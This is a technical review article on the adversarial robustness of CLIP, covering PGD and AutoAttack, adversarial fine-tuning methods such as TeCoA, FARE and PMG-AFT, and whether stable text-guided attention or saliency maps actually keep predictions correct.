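# Adversarial robustness of attention and saliency maps in vision-language models

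## CLIP, adversarial images and how robustness is measured

Vision-language models are neural networks that relate images to text. One of the most widely used is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Later systems, such as the image-chat model LLaVA, use it to read images. A user can take CLIP's internal features and compute a grid of scores showing which regions of an image match a given text. The grid is usually drawn as a heatmap. Here, "map" means such a grid, whether it is an attention map or a saliency map. Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can shift the map, and they can also make CLIP name the wrong object. Since 2024, several research groups have trained CLIP to keep its map stable under such changes, hoping that this would also keep its answers correct.

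### How CLIP assigns a class

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and both embeddings have the same length so that they can be compared. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training raised the cosine similarity between the embeddings of true pairs and lowered it for false pairings. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

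Classification reuses this ability. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and the text encoder embeds each sentence. The class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with the image is the prediction. To turn the similarities into probabilities, CLIP divides them by a number called the temperature, τ, and applies a softmax:

p(k | x) = exp(cos(f(x), g(tₖ)) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f(x), g(tⱼ)) / τ)

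Here f is the image encoder, g the text encoder, x the image and tₖ the sentence for class k.

The temperature has a large effect because CLIP's cosines lie close together. *AGFT* (Cui, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.29 for the best-matching class on unattacked images and about 0.22 across all the candidate classes. In the pre-trained model τ is 1/100, so these gaps become 100 times larger before the softmax. If an image has a cosine of 0.29 with "dog", 0.26 with "cat" and 0.22 with "goldfish", the probabilities are about 95%, just under 5%, and under 0.1%. An attacker who raises the "cat" cosine by 0.03 makes "cat" as likely as "dog".

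Researchers call this kind of classification zero-shot because CLIP was not trained on the task. The best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its labelled training images. Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" more loosely than the older literature does. They apply it to any dataset the model was not trained for, even if the model has already seen the classes in it. The robustness papers use the term the same way.

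Most of the robustness work uses a vision transformer as the image encoder, a design described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a token), and passes the tokens through a stack of layers in which every token draws on all the others. ViT-B/32, the version discussed below, uses patches 32 pixels wide, so a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 7 × 7 = 49 patches. The layers also process one extra token, the class token, which does not correspond to any part of the image. After the last layer, CLIP projects the class token's vector to the length of the text embeddings and uses the result as the image embedding. Classification does not use the last layer's 49 patch vectors, but researchers use them to build text-guided maps.

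### Adversarial images and how attackers make them

An adversarial image is an ordinary image with a small change chosen to make the model get it wrong. The attack radius, ε, is the most that any colour value of any pixel may change. With values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1/255 is one step between the 256 brightness levels in a normal image file, which is too small to notice. But the encoder's input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 such values, and the attacker may change each one in whichever direction does the most harm, so the tiny effects add up.

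Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way of choosing the directions. The attacker needs the model's weights, and takes as the loss L the model's error on the correct class. Starting from a random point within the radius, PGD repeats one step:

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇L(x)) )

The gradient ∇L(x) indicates whether raising each pixel value would raise the loss. PGD keeps only the gradient's sign, moves every value by the step size α in that direction, and then projects (Π) any value that has left the permitted range back into it.

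With a radius and step size of 1/255, a value of 120 on the scale from 0 to 255 can end up anywhere from 119 to 121. If the random start puts it at 120.4 and the gradient there is +0.003, the first step takes it to 121.4, which is out of range, so the projection sets it to 121. The other values have also moved, so the gradient is now different. If it has become −0.0007, the next step takes the value back to 120. Only the sign of the gradient affects the step, because when the limit applies to each value separately, the best attack on a locally linear model moves every value as far as allowed in the direction that increases the loss, however small its effect. The number in a name such as PGD-10 is the number of steps.

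PGD has settings that someone must choose, and a bad choice makes a weak model look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built AutoAttack to take that choice away. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adapts as the attack goes on.
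- APGD-DLR does the same with a loss based on ratios of score differences, which does not change when a model multiplies all its scores by a constant.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square Attack changes square areas at random and keeps what hurts, so it needs no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. This is stricter than using only the single most successful attack because, as Croce and Hein point out, two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different images. The gradient-free attack is included for models whose gradients mislead PGD, a problem called gradient masking.

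### What the accuracy figures count

Clean accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under an attack, and it means little unless the attack and its radius are stated. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, tested the original, undefended CLIP at a radius of 1/255 on 16 datasets. Its average robust accuracy was 17.38% under 10-step PGD and 1.74% under AutoAttack. On the same datasets, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, reported 4.90% under 100-step PGD and 0.09% under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy measured with one attack is therefore an upper bound, because a stronger attack may break images that the first did not.

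Zero-shot robustness is a model's ability to withstand attacks on datasets that were not used in its defence. Researchers measure it by fine-tuning CLIP against attacks on one dataset and then attacking it on others, writing new sentences to describe the classes in each.

A common protocol, which Wang and colleagues used and Yu and colleagues adopted with small changes, fine-tunes all the weights of CLIP ViT-B/32's image encoder on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and keeps the text encoder frozen. Training uses only two PGD steps, at radius 1/255, because the attack must be rerun on every batch. Yu and colleagues report that training takes three to four hours on an RTX 3090 graphics card. Testing covers Tiny-ImageNet and 15 other datasets: general objects (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, ImageNet, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256), fine-grained categories (pets, flowers,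 cars, aircraft and food), scenes, textures, satellite images and slides of lymph-node tissue. The main result is the unweighted average of the 16 accuracies.

That average includes some datasets that are poor tests of zero-shot robustness. Tiny-ImageNet is not a zero-shot test, as both groups acknowledge, and ImageNet is hardly one either, because it contains all of Tiny-ImageNet's classes. The tissue dataset, PCAM, has only two classes, tumour and no tumour, so a model that gave the same answer for every slide would score about 50% under any attack. In the tables of Yu and colleagues, most of the adversarially fine-tuned models score close to that, with about 50% on clean PCAM images and 47% to 49% on attacked ones. Undefended CLIP scores 0.11% on the attacked images, so about three points of the average gain over it may come from models whose answers no longer depend on the slides.

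Papers differ even on the average accuracy of undefended CLIP on clean images, which Wang and colleagues report as 59.98% and Yu and colleagues as 64.42%. Most of the gap comes from one dataset, Caltech-101, on which the same model scores 32% in the older paper and 85% in the newer one. Differences in the class sentences or the label files could explain this. A lead of a point or two between figures from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

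### Fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images

Adversarial training goes back to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which framed it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the change to each image that raises the loss most, which PGD solves approximately. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. Training CLIP this way from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs would take far too much computation, so researchers use adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the finished model a little further on attacked images.

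Fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images can erase some of what it had learned, for example about flowers or aircraft. Wang and colleagues found that this training moved the weights further from their original values than training on clean images did. Every method therefore holds something fixed while the image changes, and the methods differ mainly in what they hold fixed. Three of them, all from before 2025, are the usual baselines.

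**TeCoA**, by Mao and colleagues, trains CLIP to keep an attacked image matched to the text of its class. The loss is −log p(y | x′), where x′ is the attacked image, y its true class, and p the zero-shot formula given earlier. With the text encoder frozen, this is the ordinary classification loss of CLIP's own zero-shot classifier, and it involves only the class names of the fine-tuning dataset. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of the field, presents TeCoA as a shift away from classifying attacked images correctly and towards keeping image and text aligned, but judging by the loss, the shift seems smaller. In tests by Wang and colleagues, TeCoA raised average robust accuracy under PGD-10 from 17.38% to 26.96% but lowered clean accuracy from 59.98% to 46.99%.

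**FARE**, which Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robust CLIP*, trains the image encoder to preserve the original image embeddings, without using labels or text. Its loss is ‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖², the squared distance between the new encoder's embedding of the attacked image and the frozen original encoder's embedding of the clean one. If that distance is small, the image embedding's cosine similarity with any text embedding stays nearly the same, including for texts not considered during training. Schlarmann and colleagues found that FARE's clean zero-shot accuracy was close to the original CLIP's and its robustness was slightly below TeCoA's.

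**PMG-AFT**, the method of Wang and colleagues, holds the pre-trained model's outputs. Their abstract speaks of keeping features close, and later papers repeat this, but the loss compares class probabilities:

L = CE(P(x′), y) + KL(P(x′) ‖ P₀(x′)) + KL(P(x′) ‖ P(x))

CE is TeCoA's loss, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. P gives the class probabilities of the model in training, and P₀ those of the frozen original. All three terms have weight 1. The middle term is surprising because its reference, P₀, is undefended CLIP's prediction on the attacked image. The two models are identical when training begins, so the attack fools both. The frozen model's predictions presumably improve as the models diverge, because PGD uses only the gradients of the model in training.

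The ablation partly supports this. Adding the middle term, which keeps the model close to the original CLIP, to TeCoA raised clean accuracy from 46.99% to 58.28% but robust accuracy only from 26.96% to 28.44%, so it mostly preserved CLIP's existing abilities. Most of the added robustness came from the last term, which ties the trained model's output on the attacked image to its own output on the clean one. It raised robust accuracy to 32.04% and lowered clean accuracy by about two and a half points. Wang and colleagues also tried matching features instead of outputs, which gave lower clean and robust accuracy.

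Newer methods adapt the earlier ones. AGFT, from Cui and colleagues, replaces the hard label with the frozen CLIP's probabilities for the clean image and trains the new model to match them on the attacked image. A higher temperature softens these probabilities, so that the new model copies the ranking of the classes without the old model's confidence. At their target temperature of 1/72, the 95% for "dog" in the example above would become 89%. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) introduces QT-AFT, which adds to FARE's loss a second term that matches the attacked image to a machine-written caption of about 50 words. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) introduces the newest method, TRAG, which keeps the embedding close to the original as FARE does, but penalises movement more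 heavily in directions to which the text encoder is sensitive.

The TRAG paper also explains why the choice matters. If Δr is the change in the unit-length image embedding from the original clean one, the cosine with a text embedding s changes by s·Δr. Matching embeddings penalises Δr equally in all directions. Matching class probabilities penalises it, to a first approximation, only along the differences sᵢ − sⱼ between the text embeddings of the listed classes, each weighted by pᵢpⱼ, the product of their probabilities. If CLIP assigns similarly high probabilities to "dog" and "cat", movement along the difference between them is penalised heavily, while movement towards a class missing from the list may not be penalised at all. The derivation takes the clean image as its reference, so it fits AGFT better than PMG-AFT.

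The baselines rank differently depending on which paper tests them. The table gives average robust accuracy in per cent; a dash means the paper did not report the method.

| Tested by | Fine-tuned on | Radius | Test attack | TeCoA | FARE | PMG-AFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | PGD-10 | 26.96 | – | 31.95 |
| Yu and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | PGD-100 | 28.06 | 18.25 | 32.51 |
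| Cui and colleagues, AGFT | ImageNet | 1/255 | PGD-20 | 38.51 | – | 41.66 |
| Cui and colleagues, TRAG | ImageNet | 2/255 | two AutoAttack components | 26.33 | 29.34 | 31.99 |
| Waseda and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 21.8 | 22.4 | 23.6 |

The lists of test datasets also differ somewhat, and Waseda and colleagues used ViT-B/16, which has smaller patches. Still, FARE trails TeCoA by ten points after fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet and leads it after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Tiny-ImageNet has far fewer images, and they are smaller, which may hurt a method like FARE that learns from images alone. PMG-AFT leads in every row, but it fell to 6.69%, against 14.84% for TeCoA, when trained and tested at 4/255 in the AGFT paper.

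Fine-tuning on the larger dataset doesn't remove the worry about memorising either. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which proposes fine-tuning on image-text pairs from the web, compares its model with a PMG-AFT model fine-tuned on ImageNet. PMG-AFT does better on ImageNet itself, 39.42% to 31.15% under PGD-10, but slightly worse on each of four datasets that show ImageNet's classes in other styles and settings.

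In the TRAG paper, Cui and colleagues also measured how far each method moved the image embedding and how many of the original CLIP's correct answers survived an attack. FARE moved the embedding least of the published methods, with an average squared distance of 0.194 under attack, and kept 39.7% of the correct answers. AGFT's average squared distance was about three times as large, at 0.613, but it kept 45.0%. This bears on map alignment because a model can keep an internal quantity steadier than another model does and still lose more correct answers, even when that quantity is the embedding that produces the answer.

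A text-guided map is less directly connected to CLIP's prediction, because its scores come from the patch vectors, while CLIP classifies with the class token. Both pass through the same layers, so an attack that changes one will often change the other. Yu and colleagues took up map alignment because they saw the maps of misclassified images shift. However, the architecture does not guarantee that keeping the map stable will keep the prediction correct.

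## The kinds of map and how two maps are compared

Papers on CLIP use "attention map" for several loosely related quantities. Some are computed from the transformer's attention weights, some from derivatives of a class score, and some by comparing patch vectors with a text embedding. An attack can change one of these maps and leave another almost unchanged, so a claim that "the attention shifted" is hard to interpret without knowing which map the researchers computed.

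### Self-attention weights

Each transformer layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(s · qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(s · qᵢ·kₘ)

where s is a scaling factor. Token i then receives the weighted average Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ of the values. The weights that one token gives out always add up to 1.

Researchers usually make a map by arranging the weights that the class token gives to the 49 patches in a 7 × 7 grid. ViT-B/32 has 12 layers, and each runs 12 copies of the attention operation, called heads, in parallel with different matrices. This gives 144 grids per image, and researchers often average the 12 from the last layer.

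CLIP's image encoder never receives the text, so this map is the same whether the user asks about a dog or a car. It doesn't depend on the predicted class either, and computing it takes no gradients. In an image-chat model such as LLaVA, text and image tokens pass through the same layers of a language model, so the attention weights can depend on the text. A large weight is weak evidence that a patch mattered to the answer, since the value vector it multiplies may be small or irrelevant to the class.

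### Gradient-based maps

The simplest gradient-based map consists of the derivatives of a class score with respect to each pixel. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) take the absolute value of each derivative and divide it by the sum of these values over all pixels, so the map shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel relative to the rest.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced for convolutional networks, works on internal features instead of pixels. It generalises an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), and is easiest to derive from there. Suppose the last convolutional layer produces K grids of features, or channels, each with Z positions, and write Aᵏᵢ for the value of channel k at position i. CAM requires a network that averages each channel over all positions and then adds up the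 averages, using one weight wₖ per channel for the class in question:

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢ Aᵏᵢ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ( Σₖ wₖ Aᵏᵢ )

The second form only swaps the order of the sums, so the bracket contains one number per position. These numbers make up the CAM map, and their average is exactly the class score S.

Most networks do something more complicated after the last convolution and have no such weights. Grad-CAM replaces wₖ with the average derivative of the score over the channel:

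αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢ  and  mapᵢ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢ)

In the simple network, every derivative equals wₖ/Z, so αₖ equals wₖ up to a constant factor, and Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM except that it sets negative values to zero. In any other network, Grad-CAM is an approximation. Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because those positions probably belong to other classes. They report that maps that kept these values sometimes highlighted more than the target class and located it less accurately.

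The score S can be any differentiable output, including the score for a word in a caption. For CLIP, it can be the cosine similarity between the image and a sentence, so the map depends on that sentence. The user has to choose a class, usually the one the model predicted. If an attack changes the prediction from "dog" to "cat" and the user draws the map for the predicted class each time, the two maps are computed from different scores and may differ even if the evidence for "dog" has not changed.

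### Text-guided maps

The map at the centre of the alignment methods is simpler. Let F(x) be the matrix of patch vectors from the end of CLIP's image encoder, with one row per patch, and g(t) the embedding of a text t. Then

A(x) = F(x) · g(t)

is a column with one similarity per patch. For ViT-B/32 it has 49 entries. Yu and colleagues reshape it into a 7 × 7 grid, enlarge the grid to the size of the image and normalise it. All the detail in the final heatmap that is finer than a 32-pixel patch therefore comes from interpolation.

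Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compute nearly the same map in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* and specify the normalisation. They scale the patch and text vectors to unit length, multiply them, and then apply min-max normalisation, which subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range so that the map runs from 0 to 1. The min-max step makes heatmaps easy to look at but hides how strong the match was. Similarities of (0.101, 0.100, 0.100, 0.100) and of (0.30, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) both become (1, 0, 0, 0). CLIP's cosine similarities are close to one another, so a vivid heatmap may reflect very small differences.

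Although Yu and colleagues call this "text-guided attention", the formula contains no attention weights. Computing the map takes one pass through the network and no gradients. They compute it only for the text of the true class, so the text stays the same when the prediction changes. This avoids the problem described above but requires the label. Variants include a complementary map, which also uses a sentence negating the class, and a bidirectional attribution map, which scores the words of the text as well as the image.

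| Map | Depends on the text | Depends on the predicted class | Uses gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention weights | No, in CLIP | No | No |
| Grad-CAM | Yes, through the score | Only if the user chooses that class, as is usual | Yes |
| Text-guided map | Yes | No, if the user fixes the text, for example to the true class | No |

The last column probably helps explain why text-guided maps became popular for training. A loss that compares maps has to be differentiated with respect to the model's weights. Ordinary backpropagation does this for a text-guided map, but a Grad-CAM map already contains derivatives, so training has to differentiate them a second time.

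### Whether a stable map means a stable score

For example, a model might divide an image into four patches in a row and score a class by averaging the patches' similarities to it, as a CAM network does. For the true class, "dog", the similarities are (0.30, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10), so the score is 0.15.

Suppose an attack changes the patch values to (0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.30). The highest value moves from the first patch to the last, but the average is still 0.15, so the score can stay stable even when the map changes.

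If the attack instead halves every value, to (0.15, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), the score falls to 0.075. The two heatmaps are still identical, because min-max normalisation gives (1, 0, 0, 0) both before and after the attack. A stable map therefore does not guarantee a stable score either.

Without normalisation, the comparison would reveal the halving, but it would still miss changes in the scores of other classes, which also affect the prediction. If the attack raises the score for "cat" from 0.12 to 0.16, the model predicts "cat" even if every similarity to "dog" is unchanged. Because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, a patch vector can easily move towards one text embedding without moving away from another. Aligning the map of the true class does not directly limit this movement.

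These cases show only what is possible. Experiments are needed to determine how often the map and the score change together under real attacks.

In CLIP's vision transformers, the link between the text-guided map and CLIP's score is even weaker, because the image embedding comes from the class token rather than from an average of the patches. The map uses the final patch vectors, which the last layer computes in parallel with the final class-token vector from the same inputs. The final patch vectors therefore don't affect the class token, and the derivative of CLIP's score with respect to them is exactly zero. A Grad-CAM map of this encoder must use features from an earlier point.

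CLIP's original training therefore never compared the patch vectors with any text. The patch vectors match texts to a useful degree only as a by-product of the matrices that all tokens share, and there was little reason to expect the match to be accurate.

### Defects of the maps on clean images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, reported that CLIP's similarity maps favour the background over the object. At the time they attributed this to the way CLIP pools its features, and retrained the model with a different pooling step. Their 2023 paper measured the problem on five CLIP models and four datasets with hand-drawn object outlines. The measure was the average map value on the object minus the average value off it, on a scale from −100% to 100%.

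The contrast was negative in all twenty cases. For ViT-B/32 it ranged from −17.68% to −24.06% across datasets. Inverting the map could therefore give a user a better idea of where the object is. Grad-CAM did little better. Its contrast was between −11.05% and −18.91% on ViT-B/16. On the convolutional ResNet-50 version of CLIP it was positive but below 2%, so the map hardly distinguished the object from its surroundings.

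By 2023 Li and colleagues had a different diagnosis. First, the self-attention weights connect patches that show different things, so a patch on the object takes in a lot of information from the background. The second part concerns the scattered hot spots in irrelevant places. The map stayed very similar when the researchers replaced the class name with an empty string, so much of the pattern does not depend on the text.

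CLIP Surgery repairs the map by changing how it uses the trained weights, without changing the weights themselves. It computes attention weights by matching values with values instead of queries with keys, so each patch mixes mainly with patches that resemble it. It also subtracts the features that the class texts have in common. Changing the attention in the last layer alone raised the contrast for ViT-B/16 on the PASCAL Context dataset from −16.73% to 29.13%.

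In the full method, a second path through the network produces the repaired map, while CLIP's predictions can still come from the original path. The same weights and the same prediction can therefore go with one map that highlights the background and another that highlights the object, so it is hard to treat either map as the definitive record of where CLIP attended.

The finding casts some doubt on the reasoning behind map alignment. Yu and colleagues train the attacked image's map to match the clean one because clean images are "known for their high-accuracy attention distribution". They acknowledge that clean maps "occasionally" highlight irrelevant regions, which is why they developed the complementary map. On Li and colleagues' figures, however, ViT-B/32's maps favour the background on average, not just occasionally. Many of the example maps that Yu and colleagues print do highlight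 the animal's head. These examples may be atypical, or the two groups may differ in some step of how they compute the maps.

Alignment could still work with a poor target, because holding 49 similarities steady limits how far an attack can move the patch vectors, whether or not the hot spot lies on the object. But a poor target weakens the explanation that training has taught the model to keep attending to the right region.

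Grad-CAM has a separate defect, which Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) demonstrated in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* on a convolutional network that they had partly masked. After the last convolution, they permanently set to zero all the weights connected to the lower 9 of 14 rows of features, so the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows could not influence the output. The network still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet (the right class was among its five best guesses), compared with 90.4% without the mask.

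They then made two sets of 100 images, each image showing one animal in the visible part and another of the same species in the invisible part. A correct map would be blank in the invisible strip at the bottom. For Grad-CAM, that strip accounted for 22.7% of the map's L2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values) on one set and 21.6% on the other. A uniform map would give 49%, so Grad-CAM favoured the visible part but still highlighted pixels that played no role. EigenCAM, a related method, scored 51.7% and 55.8%, worse than a uniform map.

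The cause is the averaging in αₖ. If a channel responds to fur and the visible fur raises the class score, the channel gets a positive weight, and Grad-CAM applies that weight at every position, including those the network ignores. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a version of this for a small untrained network whose output ignores the lower half of the features. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image isn't blank. HiResCAM, a variant that keeps a separate derivative for each position, put nothing in the invisible strip, but it also blanked out areas that do affect the output. In total it blanked out 61% of the image, when only 24% was invisible.

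They didn't test CLIP, but any method that uses one weight per channel can fail this way. A change in a Grad-CAM map may therefore be partly in regions the model doesn't use.

### Measuring how far a map has moved

Map shift is the difference between the map of a clean image, a, and the map of its attacked version, b, each with n patches. Four measures of map shift are common.

**L2 distance** is √Σᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)². It is easy to differentiate, and Yu and colleagues use it as their training loss. It compares each patch only with itself, so it does not measure how far a hot spot has moved. It also depends on whether researchers normalise the maps first. Yu and colleagues define the map with a final normalisation step, but their loss formulas contain only the products of features and text. If the code follows those formulas, the loss penalises halving every value in a map.

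**Top-k overlap** takes the k highest-scoring patches in each map and divides the number in both sets by the number in at least one. This ratio is called the intersection over union (IoU), or Jaccard index. If 6 of the top 10 patches stay the same, the IoU is 6/14, or 0.43, rather than 0.6. The IoU expected by chance rises with k. For two unrelated maps of 49 patches, it is roughly 0.1 for k = 10 and roughly a third for k = 25. The measure ignores the order of patches within the top k and below it, so with k = 10, a patch that slips from 10th to 11th place lowers the IoU as much as one that falls from first to last.

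**Spearman rank correlation** ranks the patches in each map by score and correlates the two sets of ranks. It is 1 if the order is unchanged and −1 if it is reversed. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of patches and dᵢ is the change in the rank of patch i. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023), which studies explanations of text classifiers, points out that swapping the two most important features changes the correlation as much as swapping the two least important. This can be a serious problem for images, because most patches are usually background. If the top patch of 49 drops to last place and the others keep their order, the correlation is still 0.88.

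**Earth mover's distance** treats each map as a pile of earth with the same total weight and finds the least work (weight times distance) needed to turn one pile into the other. Unlike the other three measures, it reflects how far the hot spot has moved. However, it can be the same for a small weight moved far and a large weight moved a short way, and setting the totals equal removes any change in overall strength.

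The table applies all four to the four-patch example, after min-max normalisation and with neighbouring patches one unit apart.

| | Peak moves one patch | Peak moves three patches | All values halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class score (0.15 before) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| L2 distance | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| IoU of the top patch | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | −0.33 | −0.33 | 1 |
| Earth mover's distance | 1 | 3 | 0 |

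By every measure, there is no shift in the one case where the score changed. Without the normalisation, the L2 distance would be 0.17 for the halving and 0.28 for either move of the peak.

Ghorbani and colleagues also use the distance between the two maps' centres of mass when designing attacks. This distance reflects movement of the saliency across the image, but it is zero if the saliency spreads out evenly around the same centre.

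The measures disagree on real data too. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared repeated runs of SHAP, a method that scores input features by sampling and can give a different answer each time. On a credit-scoring dataset, the L2 distance between runs exceeded a baseline from randomised explanations in about 0% of comparisons. Disagreement measured by the overlap of the top three features exceeded its own baseline in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and the sampling. Some of that disagreement will have been harmless swaps around third place. The study used tabular data and involved no attacker, but a map-alignment loss based on L2 could plausibly also stay small while the leading patches change.

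*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) applies several measures to the same attacks on CLIP, which try to change the text-guided map while keeping the prediction. When ViT-L/14 was attacked directly, the top-k IoU was 0.47 and the Spearman correlation 0.77, but a "soft" IoU was 0.98. The soft version passes each map through a softmax, then divides the sum of the patch-by-patch minima by the sum of the maxima. CLIP's similarities differ so little between patches that a softmax without a small temperature makes them almost uniform. For example, if one patch is at 0.30 and the other 48 are at 0.10, moving the peak to any other patch still gives a soft IoU of 0.99 at a temperature of 1. The 0.98 is therefore not evidence that the maps stayed the same.

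In Babadi and Karimipour's results, earth mover's distance and IoU rank the attacks differently. Images attacked on ViT-B/32 and then shown to ViT-L/14 kept more of the top patches than images in the direct attack, with an IoU of 0.63, but their earth mover's distance was almost three times as large, 0.0175 against 0.0062. They compute the distance on "flattened" scores, with the grid written out as a single list, so information about which patches are neighbours is lost. If the calculation then compares only the two collections of values, as some standard software does, the distance doesn't depend on location, and moving the peak from the first patch to the last would give a distance of zero.

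Maps change even under harmless noise, so whatever the measure, the shift caused by an attack needs to be compared with the shift caused by random noise. Ghorbani and colleagues used a control that changed every pixel by the full attack radius in a random direction. Only the shift beyond that control's is evidence that the attacker's choice of directions mattered.

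## How the maps change when an attack changes the prediction

The map-alignment methods for CLIP start from an observation that Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) report in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*. When PGD makes CLIP misclassify an image, the text-guided map also changes. Its hot spot moves to another object or to the background, or the map fades. Their 2026 journal paper repeats the observation and uses it to explain why the attack works.

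Their evidence is a figure of eight images. For a German shepherd, a standard poodle and a golden retriever, the clean map highlights the dog's head and the attacked map highlights something else. CLIP labels the attacked images "jinrikisha" (a rickshaw), "chimpanzee" and "chihuahua". For another poodle, the hot spot moves to a different object, and CLIP predicts "swimming trunks". For a chihuahua and a goose, the hot spot moves to the background, and CLIP predicts "Egyptian cat" and "albatross".

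All eight attacks in the figure worked, so there are no failed attacks to compare them with. The figure also has no images with random noise of the same size, and the main text of the journal paper doesn't report an average shift over a dataset. The figure therefore shows that such shifts happen, but not how often.

Yu and colleagues compute the map only for the true class, so a hot spot on another object in the "poodle" map means that the patches there now match "poodle" better than the patches on the dog do. The figure doesn't include a map for "swimming trunks", which would be needed to test whether CLIP predicted "swimming trunks" because it was using the patches that show trunks.

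Some of the wrong answers also sit awkwardly with the idea that CLIP had stopped using the animal. A chihuahua is still a dog and an albatross is still a bird, so CLIP was probably getting something from the animal even after the true-class map had moved off it. (For the albatross, the background alone might have been enough.)

### Measuring the shift over a whole dataset

Nobody seems to have published a dataset-wide measurement of how CLIP's text-guided map shifts under attacks that change the prediction. The nearest equivalent is for InceptionV3, a vision-only classifier. In *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation*, Wu, Sang and colleagues (2018) attacked the 38,245 ImageNet validation images that InceptionV3 classified correctly. They attacked each image with a single gradient step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability.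 This changed the prediction for 74.1% of the images.

They then compared the 8 × 8 Grad-CAM maps of the clean and attacked images by measuring the overlap (IoU) of their highest-scoring cells. The last column of the table is a rough calculation of the overlap two unrelated maps would have.

| Cells kept | Attack succeeded | Attack failed | Unrelated maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.393 | 0.574 | 0.04 |
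| 10 | 0.490 | 0.677 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.609 | 0.766 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.676 | 0.807 | 0.31 |

Successful attacks moved the map more than failed ones, however many cells were compared. But failed attacks also moved it, and successful ones left much of it unchanged. The IoU of 0.393 for successful attacks means that nearly three of the top five cells stayed in place, and the IoU of 0.574 for failed attacks means that between three and four did. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with LIME, an explanation method that doesn't use Grad-CAM's formula.

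Repeating the attack separates the two effects further. The attack had changed 96.8% of the predictions after two rounds and 98.1% after three. In the third round, the overlap for successful attacks fell from 0.277 to 0.209, although few predictions were left to change. The map can evidently keep changing after the prediction has flipped. By the third round the images were visibly different from the originals, so these figures don't describe attacks at a small radius.

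Wu and colleagues also looked at the maps before any attack. On 5,857 images, the clean map's highlighted area overlapped the object's bounding box by less than half. The attack succeeded on 82.8% of these images, compared with 74.1% overall. This doesn't show that poor maps cause the vulnerability, since a small or cluttered object could produce both a poor map and a fragile prediction.

### Whether the shift causes the error

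The argument for map alignment is that attacks shift the map and the shift causes the wrong prediction, so restoring the map should restore the prediction. The claim that attacks shift maps has reasonable support, though most of the numbers come from other networks. The causal claim has much weaker support. Yu and colleagues state it directly, writing that in the swimming-trunks image the shift leads to an incorrect object, "resulting in mis-classification".

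This can't be literally true for CLIP's vision transformers, because the final patch vectors used to compute the map don't affect the class token. Replacing all 49 final patch vectors of an attacked image with those of the clean image would restore the original map but leave the wrong prediction unchanged.

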